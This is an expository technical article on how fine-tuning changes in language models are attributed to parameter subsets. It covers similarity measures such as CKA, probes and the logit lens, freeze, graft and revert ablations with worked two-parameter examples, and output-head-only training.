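# Which Parameters Account for What Fine-Tuning Changes: Frozen Backbones, Output Heads, Normalisation Layers and Low-Rank Adapters as Ablations

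## Fine-tuning, hidden representations and how change in them is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already gone through a long first round of training, its pretraining. A language model spends pretraining learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a smaller, narrower set of examples, for instance film reviews with their sentiment labels. In full fine-tuning every parameter, meaning every adjustable number in the network, may change. Subtracting the pretrained parameters from the fine-tuned ones leaves the update:

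Δ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pretrained)

It has one entry per parameter, which for many models means billions of entries.

The cause of any change in the model's behaviour lies somewhere in those entries. Researchers look for it with ablations. They either freeze part of the network during fine-tuning, or let everything change and afterwards undo or transplant part of the change. In both cases they need names for the parts and a measure of how far the model's internal states have moved. The usual measures disagree more often than a newcomer would expect, mostly for reasons one can work out mathematically.

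### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. An embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the model begins by looking up the vector of each token in the input. Each position in the text then carries its vector through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step from layer ℓ to the next as

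h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

where h is the vector at one position and F is whatever the layer computes.

F consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention block uses four weight matrices (query, key, value and output) to score earlier positions for relevance and add a weighted average of their information to the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. It widens the vector with one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and narrows the result with another matrix.

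A normalisation layer precedes each block. One type, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Another type, RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, omits the mean subtraction and the bias. A final normalisation layer follows the last block and feeds the output head, a linear map that turns the final vector into a score for every token (or every class, in a classifier). The backbone is everything except the output head, including the final normalisation layer.

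These parts differ greatly in size. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, of which the feed-forward blocks hold about 57 million, the embeddings 39 million and the attention blocks 28 million. All 25 normalisation layers together hold 38,400. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embedding and output head, so training the head also changes the embedding.

A hidden representation is the vector that the model computes for a given input at a given layer and position. It can be read at different points within a layer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reads it twice per layer, just before attention and just before the feed-forward block. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, checked the widely used HuggingFace code for Llama and Qwen models and found that it returns raw residual-stream vectors for every layer but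 the last, whose vector it returns after the final normalisation. A jump at the last layer of a plot may be partly due to this normalisation.

### Why attribute a change to some of the parameters

One reason is that behaviour and representations can part company. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on sequences that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped generating the deleted rules. Their hidden representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps, until a slow, noisy drift of the parameters wore them away. A model that has stopped doing something may therefore still have the machinery for it, and for safety training it matters whether the update reached that machinery. Another reason is practical.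 Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, located the components that two unlike tasks shared, froze them, and trained the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations of model and tasks, performance on the second task came out better than after full fine-tuning, by 2% to 84%. (They also found that the layers that change most are often not the ones that matter most.)

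### Distances between matched hidden states

The simplest way to measure the change is to run the same inputs through the pretrained and fine-tuned models and compare their hidden vectors, h and h′, at the same layer and position. The vectors can be compared by Euclidean distance, ‖h − h′‖, or by cosine similarity, h·h′ / (‖h‖‖h′‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. These comparisons make sense only because the fine-tuned model started as the pretrained one, so coordinate 17 in one plausibly corresponds to coordinate 17 in the other, unlike in two models trained separately from scratch.

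The measure separates heavy training from light. Tsatsos compared four base models with reasoning models that a developer had fine-tuned from them on 800,000 samples from a stronger model. The cosine for a given prompt was 0.79 to 0.96. It was 0.9998 or higher for checkpoints that had undergone only reinforcement learning, which had hardly changed.

Cosine similarity ignores length. Euclidean distance includes it but has no natural unit, so a distance of 5 at one layer and 50 at another may reflect the same degree of change. A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate both measures. Belrose and colleagues found that two outlier dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the covariance of its hidden states from that layer on. A cosine of 0.99 between unscaled vectors may therefore show little more than that a few very large coordinates barely changed. When Tsatsos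 compared directions in activation space without rescaling the coordinates, the cosines within a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on which subset of prompts he used. He declined to interpret those values and instead divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted a score that would work without matching coordinates. Feed n inputs to both models. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the hidden representations from one model and Y the same for the other, each with the mean of every column subtracted. Linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is

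CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent reading is easier to picture. XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of dot products that records how similar each input is to every other input inside the first model, and YYᵀ is the same table for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating the hidden space preserves every dot product, so it doesn't change CKA. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number doesn't change it either, nor does adding the same vector to all of them, since centring removes the added vector. Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances but did not make CKA invariant to every invertible linear map, because a score with that invariance would be the same for every full-rank representation whose width is at least the number of inputs.

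As an example, four inputs have the two-dimensional hidden representations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first two belong to class A and the others to class B. If fine-tuning rotates the whole space by 90 degrees, the points become (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). Each point is now at right angles to its original position, so every cosine is 0. For CKA, XᵀX is diagonal with entries 16 and 4, YᵀY is diagonal with entries 4 and 16, and YᵀX has zeros on its diagonal and −4 and 16 off it. The numerator is 16 + 256 = 272 and the denominator is √272 × √272 = 272, so CKA is exactly 1. The table adds a smaller rotation and two linear classifiers, which the next part discusses.

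| Measure | Rotation by 30° | Rotation by 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, each point | 0.87 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance, each point | 1.16 | 3.16 |
| CKA | 1 | 1 |
| Old classifier, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Refitted classifier, correct answers | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Whether the rotation matters depends on the next weight matrix. If that matrix has rotated to match, the model computes just what it did before, and the cosine of 0 is misleading. If it is frozen, as it will be in many of the experiments that restrict training, it receives input in the wrong coordinates, and the CKA of 1 is misleading. A CKA of 1 means that a representation is unchanged up to a rotation (or reflection), a uniform rescaling and a shift, so Li and colleagues are wrong to take it to mean that fine-tuning left a layer's representation unchanged. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language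 Models* (2026) uses CKA more safely, comparing each checkpoint with the pretrained model and treating a fall in the score as a sign of drift.

Even a fall in CKA needs careful interpretation. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that if two copies of a large set of representations are identical, moving a single example far enough away in one copy can bring the CKA between them close to zero. Moving one whole class away from another also lowers CKA, even when the same linear classifier still sorts every example with the same margin. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. When the training objective rewarded models for low CKA with one another, the score fell but their output behaviour stayed very similar.

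Sample size distorts the score in the other direction. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that unrelated representations get a positive CKA that grows with the width d of the hidden state relative to the number of examples n. For independent features of equal variance, their analysis implies a score of roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.80 for a width of 4,096 and 1,000 examples. Real hidden states have a few dominant directions and so a smaller effective width, but 1,000 examples is still not many. They correct for this by shuffling the order of the inputs in one of the two models, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. This gives a sensible zero for comparing models that may be unrelated. It helps less with fine-tuning, where the two models are known to be related and the question is how far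 the score has fallen from 1.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, although corrections such as the one in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) reduce the bias. They study the squared distance between the two similarity tables instead of the cosine. This distance has an unbiased estimator, and the bound on its error does not worsen as the inputs grow more complex. However, the distance is as insensitive to rotation as CKA is, and the usual bootstrap error bars become unreliable when the true distance is at or near zero, as it is for a lightly fine-tuned model.

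A last difficulty is that CKA can fall even when a model has neither gained nor lost features. Networks appear to store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, derive that CKA then depends on how each network packs its features. Two networks with identical features but independent random packings have a CKA of only about the ratio of neurons to features, when that ratio is small. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's packing, so a drop that large is unlikely, but a partial repacking would still lower CKA.

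### Linear probes

A linear probe tests only whether a linear classifier can recover some property of the input from the hidden representation. One records the representations x of labelled inputs and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score w·x + b separates the classes. Researchers can use a probe on a fine-tuned model in two ways, which measure different things.

Refitting the probe on the fine-tuned model tests whether the information is still linearly available somewhere in the representation. In the example above, the original probe reads the first coordinate, and a probe refitted after the 90-degree turn reads the second with no loss of accuracy. Given enough data, refitting can compensate for any invertible linear distortion of the space, including distortions that would break the computation of later frozen layers.

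Keeping the old probe is a stricter test, since it fails after a rotation of 90 degrees. It still passes at 30 degrees because its score depends only on movement along w. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can therefore move in 4,095 independent directions without changing the score. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, while the probes' AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. If rotation alone had weakened the probes on the four reasoning models, they should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation between the classes. They kept 88% to 98%, which is consistent with part of the rotation being perpendicular to w.

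Probes also do not show whether the model uses the information they detect. Some of the stability may even come from the text, which is the same for both models. On Tsatsos's main test, a classifier that saw only the characters of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.728, against 0.878 to 0.931 for the base models' probes. On a second set of prompts, the Llama probe's advantage over this classifier shrank to 0.03.

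### Decoding a middle layer through the output head

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the hidden state at a middle layer, applies the final normalisation and the output head W, and reads off the tokens that score highest:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm[h] · W

This is equivalent to deleting everything the remaining layers would have added. The result looks like the model's provisional prediction, and in GPT-2 it converges fairly steadily on the final prediction.

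The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents information in the format the output head uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this may not be true, and that the lens is correlational even if it is. The lens misses information in other formats. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that a token ranked first at layer 10 may never reach the output, because later layers can overwrite it. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was biased towards some tokens over others by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family differed by 0.0068 bits. The lens is least reliable in early layers, where *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked tokens came mostly from outside the thousand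 most frequent, and concluded that such readings are hard to trust.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a linear map and an offset for each layer that translate its hidden states into the final layer's format. They fitted these translators on LLaMA 13B and reused them on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The resulting predictions were at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. Belrose and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the lens uses. That may be right, but a reused translator is fixed and linear, like a reused probe, and can miss changes in the hidden states in the same way.

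Full fine-tuning also changes the output head and the final normalisation, so a middle layer's hidden state can decode to different tokens before and after fine-tuning even if it has not changed. When Li and colleagues decoded their models layer by layer, task scores rose mostly in the later layers, and they added CKA because the lens result depends on the head. Swapping the normalisation and head between the two models would more directly separate changes in the hidden states from changes in the readout. Decoding both models' hidden states through the pretrained normalisation and head shows what the hidden states contribute, and decoding the pretrained hidden states through the fine-tuned ones shows what the new readout does by itself.

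## What it means for a set of parameters to be responsible for a change

If a model becomes good at classifying film reviews after fine-tuning changes every layer, someone might credit its normalisation layers. They could mean that training those layers alone would have been enough, or that the improvement in this particular model comes from the changes to those layers. Either claim can be true without the other, and testing them requires different experiments.

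### Four tests

Write θ₀ for the pretrained parameters, θ₁ for the parameters after full fine-tuning, and Δ = θ₁ − θ₀ for the update. A mask m has one entry per parameter: 1 for parameters in the candidate set S and 0 for the rest. The product m ⊙ Δ, taken entry by entry, keeps the part of the update that lies in S and sets everything else to zero. Restricted training applies the mask at every step:

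θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ ∇L(θ)

Here η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. Let Train(m) be the final parameters when this process starts from θ₀, so full fine-tuning gives Train(1).

| Test | Resulting parameters | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Train only S | Train(m) | Can training produce the effect by changing S alone? |
| Freeze S, train the rest | Train(1 − m) | Can training produce the effect without changing S? |
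| Graft S | θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ | Is S's part of this update enough to produce the effect? |
| Revert S | θ₁ − m ⊙ Δ | Does the fine-tuned model need S's part of its update? |

In the two training tests, the trainable parameters can compensate for the frozen ones, so the results show what training can do. Grafting and reversion involve no further training, so they show what one finished run did.

Freezing S is the same as training only the parameters outside S, and reverting S produces the same model as grafting everything outside S. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) use the second equivalence in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* to test whether a candidate set is necessary. They graft everything outside the set and check whether the newly learned facts disappear.

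A frozen block stays in the model. As *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) notes, it still runs in the forward pass, and gradients still pass through it to earlier trainable parts.

Interpretability researchers ask similar questions about circuits, the small sets of components behind a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls a circuit necessary if removing it degrades performance, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour alone. Reversion and grafting also test necessity and sufficiency, but they test the update rather than the parameters themselves. If fine-tuning left a layer unchanged, reverting that layer has no effect, although deleting it might severely degrade the model's performance.

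The result of an ablation can depend heavily on what replaces the removed part. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set the activations of 12 selected neurons to zero in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities, and the model's margin for the right answer fell by 27%. When he instead gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model depended on, but he found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question. For fine-tuning, the pretrained values are the natural replacement, since the question is what changed relative to them.

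### Recovery

Recovery expresses a result as a share of what full fine-tuning achieved:

recovery = (subset score − pretrained score) / (full score − pretrained score)

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) applied the same calculation to two checkpoints of a single pretraining run. The model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands someone a drink, and the right next word is Mary. An early checkpoint of Pythia 160M scores John higher by 0.753 on average, and the final model scores the correct name higher by 3.790. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the final parameters of one attention head into the early checkpoint, it preferred the correct name by 0.849. Recovery is therefore (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35%. Recovery can be quite different for the same transplant if another score is used. Accuracy in choosing between the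 two names rose from 32% to 69%, which is more than half the distance to a perfect score, so recovery measured by accuracy is also more than half.

The ratio is also unreliable when full fine-tuning made little difference. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, continued the training of Gemma 3 4B on text from five language families, with a separate model for each family. Average reading comprehension went from 69.9% to 69.6%. Reverting six middle layers brought it to 71.2%, a recovery of about −430% by the formula. Recovery can also be negative when a transplant helps. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, copied layers from reasoning-trained models into instruction-tuned ones. In their 8-billion-parameter Ministral pair, the donor did worse than the host on held-out mathematics problems, yet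 the transplant improved the host, so recovery would be negative. Reading the raw scores first is safer.

### A model with two parameters

We can work out all four tests completely for the model f(x) = a·b·x. Its one hidden value is a·x, which b multiplies to give the output. After pretraining, a = b = 1, so the model returns its input. The fine-tuning target is 2x.

At x = 1 the loss is ½(ab − 2)². Its gradient is (ab − 2)b with respect to a and (ab − 2)a with respect to b. Because a and b start equal, their gradients are equal, and the parameters remain equal at every step. Full training therefore ends at a = b = √2, about 1.414. If only a may change, b stays at 1 and a ends at 2. The same holds with a and b swapped.

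The table gives the result of each test with S = {a}, at x = 1.

| Model | a | b | Hidden value | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 2 | 100% |
| Train only a | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Freeze a, train b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| Graft a | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 41% |
| Revert a | 1 | 1.414 | 1 | 1.414 | 41% |

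Judged by the training tests, a is entirely sufficient and entirely dispensable. In the model that full fine-tuning produced, a's update is neither sufficient nor dispensable, because it gives only 41% of the effect by itself and removing it eliminates 59% of it.

A different training run would have given different grafting results. If a's learning rate is four times b's and the steps are small, training ends at about a = 1.66 and b = 1.20. Grafting a then recovers 66%, and grafting b recovers 20%. The training tests still give 100% for each parameter.

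Real models show similar disagreements. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) reports that training only the biases of RoBERTa, 0.1% of its parameters, scores 87.8% on a sentence-pair task, compared with 88.0% for full fine-tuning. But grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model onto the pretrained model works poorly, so full fine-tuning doesn't put the solution in the biases, even though they can learn the task when trained alone.

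Freezing and reversion can also give different results. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on English mathematics problems, which raised their average test accuracy from 78.4% to 80.1%. Freezing the bottom six and top two layers gave 79.7%, recovering 76% of the gain. Training everything and then reverting those layers gave 80.0%, or 94% of the gain. When they picked the middle layers instead, freezing gave 78.2% (−12%) and reversion 78.9% (29%). Reversion did at least as well as freezing for all four choices of layers, unlike in the two-parameter model, where freezing did better because b made up for a. Bandarkar and Peng argue that freezing makes the updates to the remaining parameters worse. The recovery percentages are unreliable, however, because the full gain is only 1.7 points, or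 about four of the test's 250 problems per model.

Ahuja and Blevins report a larger effect. For Romance languages, continued training raised the translation score from 34.4 to 54.9. Reverting layers 5 to 10 afterwards gave 56.4, or 107% of the original gain, while freezing them from the start gave 49.5, or 74%. On reading comprehension, with a different set of layers, the two methods gave almost identical results (71.2% and 71.1% on average). Ahuja and Blevins suggest that freezing changed how the rest of the network adapted, whereas reversion kept updates that had developed without the constraint. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly, but it describes the difference between Train(1 − m) and θ₁ − m ⊙ Δ well.

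### Equal outputs, different hidden values

Full fine-tuning, training a alone and training b alone all give the function 2x. No test of behaviour could tell them apart, on any input. Yet at x = 1 their hidden values are 1.414, 2 and 1. The hidden value moved by 0.414 in full fine-tuning, by more than twice as much when only a was trainable, and not at all when only b was. Matching the behaviour of full fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that restricted training has matched its representational change. (Cosine similarity and CKA would miss the difference here, because only the length of the hidden vector changes.)

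Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analyse the general case, in which matrices W₁ and W₂ replace a and b. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but multiplies every hidden representation by Q. They characterise all the solutions of such a network and show that it can solve its task with almost arbitrary hidden representations, including one in which the hidden vectors of the training items form the shape of an elephant. Nonlinear networks have much of the same freedom. They also took a network trained on handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activations on 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

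Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and follows the gradient, so it doesn't pick among these solutions at random. Braun and colleagues also show that extra conditions greatly reduce the freedom. Among networks with the smallest possible sum of squared weights, the data determine the similarities between hidden representations. Full fine-tuning of a and b ends at such a solution, where a² + b² is 4, compared with 5 when only one of them changes. We therefore have to measure how far restricted and full fine-tuning differ inside a real model.

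For a fixed input, the hidden value a·x doesn't depend on the later parameter b, so grafting or reverting b cannot change it. But b does influence it during training, where a stops at 1.414 if b is trainable and continues to 2 if b is frozen. Freezing the top of a network can therefore increase the representational change further down.

### Interaction and the division of credit

Grafting a recovers 41% and grafting b recovers 41%, which leaves 17% after rounding. Multiplying out the output shows where it comes from. With updates of 0.414 to each parameter,

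(1 + 0.414)(1 + 0.414) − 1 = 0.414 + 0.414 + 0.172

and the last term is the product of the two updates. It exists only when both are present. In general, if v(A) is the recovery from grafting A, the interaction between two sets is

I(A, B) = v(A and B together) − v(A) − v(B)

When B contains everything outside A, the interaction equals the share of the effect lost by reverting A minus the share gained by grafting A. In the example, this is 58.6% − 41.4%, or 17.2 percentage points. Readers can't calculate the interaction if only one of the two tests is reported.

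*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) points out that swapping in the fine-tuned late layers may have a large effect when the earlier layers are also fine-tuned, but little effect when the earlier layers are the original ones. The paper calls this difference an upstream-dependence interaction and recommends measuring both cases when tracing an effect to late layers. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) uses a similar design for speech models. At each layer boundary, it builds one hybrid with pretrained layers below and fine-tuned layers above, and another with the reverse.

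Reversion results are hard to interpret without this second measurement. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) restores the original weights of a 32-layer model four layers at a time. For four of its five fine-tuning datasets, restoring the lowest four layers cuts the score to between 3 and 22, while restoring any four of the middle layers leaves it between 53 and 60. The paper concludes that the lowest layers matter most for the fine-tuned behaviour. That may be true, but the later layers had also adapted to the altered output of the lowest ones, so restoring the lowest layers gives the later ones input they no longer fit. Grafting the four fine-tuned layers into the original model would show how much of the gain they produce on their own.

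The size and sign of an interaction also depend on the score. If the score in the two-parameter example is the reduction in squared error, each graft recovers 66% and the interaction is −31%. If the score is the logarithm of the output, each graft recovers exactly 50% and there is no interaction. The parameters are the same in every case, so whether the two updates reinforce each other depends on the scale of the score as well as on the updates.

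No experiment can determine which parameter is responsible for the 17%, because neither produces it alone. One can only choose a rule for dividing it. The best-known rule, the Shapley value from game theory, adds the parts one at a time in every possible order and averages what each part contributes when it is added. If a is added first, it contributes 41% and b contributes 59%. If b is added first, the shares are reversed, so each parameter averages 50%.

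Shapley shares always add up to the whole effect, which is convenient, but they can conceal how the parts work together. Two sets A and B get equal shares in all of these cases:

| Case | Graft A | Graft B | Lost by reverting A | Interaction | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| Both are needed | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100% | 50% and 50% |
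| Either is enough | 100% | 100% | 0% | −100% | 50% and 50% |

Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because they require the score of every subset, and a model with 28 layers has 268 million subsets of layers. In some cases a formula avoids this enumeration. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, studies how far the inputs of frozen neurons move when other parts of a model train. If the total movement D is a sum of contributions dᵢ from earlier components, and the quantity to share out is the squared length of D, then the Shapley value of component i is the dot product dᵢ·D. This value is negative when dᵢ points against the overall movement.

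### Inherited change

A layer's output can change because its weights changed or because its input did. The residual stream makes it possible to separate the two. Let h be the hidden state entering layer ℓ in the pretrained model (at all positions, since attention reads earlier ones) and h′ the corresponding state in the fine-tuned model. Let F be the pretrained layer's computation and F′ the fine-tuned layer's. Each layer adds its result to its input, so the change at the next layer is

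h′(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ+1) = [h′ − h] + [F(h′) − F(h)] + [F′(h′) − F(h′)]

The first bracket is the change carried over from earlier layers, and the second is the old layer's response to the altered input. Together they make up the inherited change. Only the last bracket is due to the layer's own update.

Computing this requires feeding the fine-tuned model's hidden state into the old layer. Comparing ordinary runs of the two models is not enough, because their hidden states have already diverged by the time they reach the layer. *TuCo* (2025), a method for measuring how much fine-tuning contributes to individual responses, uses this split, and *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) applies it to a model that handles images and text. The old layers' outputs and the effects of the updates, summed over layers, give the full change to the residual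 stream. However, the sum for the old layers differs from what the pretrained model would have computed, because those layers receive altered inputs.

The split also involves a choice about how to assign the interaction between the two layers' updates, and the formula above assigns all of it to the later layer. In the two-parameter model, b turns the hidden value into the output, without a residual connection, and the output rises by 1. The increase in the hidden value, passed through b's old value, accounts for 0.414 of this rise. b's own update, measured on the new hidden value, accounts for the other (1.414 − 1) × 1.414 = 0.586. Measured on the old hidden value, the same update would account for only 0.414.

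Freezing a layer makes the last bracket zero and leaves the other two unchanged. Aguilar retrained an image classifier to recognise digits while freezing a selected 55% of its neurons. The network kept 43.8% accuracy on its old task when he cut the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones, but only 5.7% when he left them intact, although the same proportion of neurons had fixed weights in both cases. In a transformer, these connections run through the residual stream, so freezing weights normally leaves them open. The representations at layer 20 can therefore change a lot even if that layer's weights don't change.

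### Minimal, smallest and unique

Papers often describe a set of parameters as minimal. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish several meanings of the word for circuits, and most carry over directly to grafts. Suppose a graft is sufficient if its recovery is at least some threshold, say 95%. A sufficient set is locally minimal if removing any one member makes it insufficient, and subset-minimal if removing any group of members makes it insufficient. The smallest sets are the sufficient ones with the fewest members.

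A locally minimal set can still contain a smaller sufficient set. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a circuit combines signals by exclusive or, under which two equal signals cancel, and the correct output is x₂. If the set contains x₂ and two copies of x₁, dropping any one of the three gives a wrong answer, but dropping both copies of x₁ gives the right one. Fine-tuning updates could behave the same way if one made a layer rotate its output by 90 degrees and another made the next layer rotate it back. Reverting either update alone would break the model, but reverting both would do no harm. Checking single members would be enough if adding parameters to a sufficient graft never spoiled it, but cancelling updates violate that condition.

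A minimal set also doesn't have to be a smallest one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the formula "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃". If all three are true, x₁ alone is enough to make the formula true, and so are x₂ and x₃ together. The pair is minimal because neither member can be removed, but it isn't a smallest set because x₁ is enough alone. A procedure that starts with everything and discards one item at a time will end at x₁ if it tries discarding x₂ first, and at the pair if it tries x₁ first. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) points out that the result depends on the order and proves that the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of items. For instance, if any six of 12 layers were enough but no five were, there would be 924 minimal sets, all of them also smallest.

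There may be more than one smallest set. When the test is training a subset alone, {a} and {b} are both smallest sets in the two-parameter model, though they share no parameters. When the test is grafting with a 95% threshold, only {a, b} is sufficient. With a 40% threshold, {a} and {b} are each sufficient again. A claim that a set is minimal therefore needs to specify both the test and the threshold.

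Yavuz tested uniqueness for activations by trying all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons. On two-step questions, replacing the activations of all 12 usually switched the model's answer to the intermediate step. In 17 of the 28 cases where it did, two subsets with no neuron in common could each make the switch. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds several circuits that reproduce a small network's behaviour perfectly, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of the same non-uniqueness in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Trained edits can also be interchangeable. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found several attention heads where editing one alone made a model as truthful as fine-tuning did.

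## Freezing the backbone: training the output head alone, then more layers

Unlike every other restricted-training experiment, training only the output head doesn't require measuring its effect on the hidden representations. The backbone keeps its pretrained weights, so a given text produces exactly the same hidden states as before, at every layer and position, and only the map from the last hidden state to the scores can change. If a new head reproduces some effect of full fine-tuning, the information behind that effect was already in the pretrained model's last hidden state, in a form that a linear map can use. The result is harder to interpret if the head fails to reproduce the effect.

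### What a linear head can learn

Let h be the last hidden state and W the head, with one row w(v) for each token v. The model's probabilities are p = softmax(Wh). If y is the correct token, the usual training loss is −log p(y), and its gradient with respect to a row is

∂L/∂w(v) = (p(v) − 1[v = y]) · h

where 1[v = y] is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A gradient step therefore adds a multiple of h to the correct token's row and subtracts multiples of h from the other rows, in proportion to the probability the model gave them. On a different input with hidden state h′, the same step changes the score of token v by

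η · (1[v = y] − p(v)) · (h · h′)

Training the head on one input changes its scores for another only to the extent that their frozen hidden states overlap. Under plain gradient descent, an input keeps its old scores if its hidden state is perpendicular to those of all the training inputs.

The loss is convex in W, so it has no poor local minima. A head that has converged and still falls short has reached the limit of what a linear map can do with those hidden states. In the CKA example, the four hidden states are (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). If the new label is the sign of the product of the two coordinates, the hidden states fully determine it, but no straight line separates the two classes, so a linear head gets at most three of the four right. A head that starts at zero never moves, because the four gradients cancel.

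*Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) adapts CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, so that its image similarities agree with a set of similarity judgments. With the visual backbone frozen, a linear head scored 0.621 for agreement on held-out judgments and a small nonlinear head scored 0.759. Low-rank adapters inside the backbone, with nearly the same number of visual parameters as the nonlinear head (about 2.36 million), scored 0.816. The nonlinear head closed 71% of the gap between the linear head and the adapters without changing the backbone's features. Someone who had tried only the linear head might have concluded that those features lacked the information.

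### How much of fine-tuning a new head recovers

The most favourable results for head-only training come from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They started from the base versions of Llama 2, froze the backbone, and added a trainable matrix ΔW to the output head. They trained ΔW to imitate the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 Chat, the version that Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The raw scores give these recoveries:

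| Test and model size | Base | Base with new head | Chat model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths, 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 53% |
| Grade-school maths, 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 | 62% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 94% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 67% |
| Harm score on harmful requests, 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
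| Harm score on harmful requests, 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Chen and colleagues call what the head can learn "superficial knowledge", and conclude that it accounts for much of alignment but not all of it. The head is shallow but not small, with about 131 million parameters in Llama 2 7B. The new head had its largest effects over roughly the first ten tokens of each answer, where it made the base model's predictions nearly match the chat model's. The match was less close further on.

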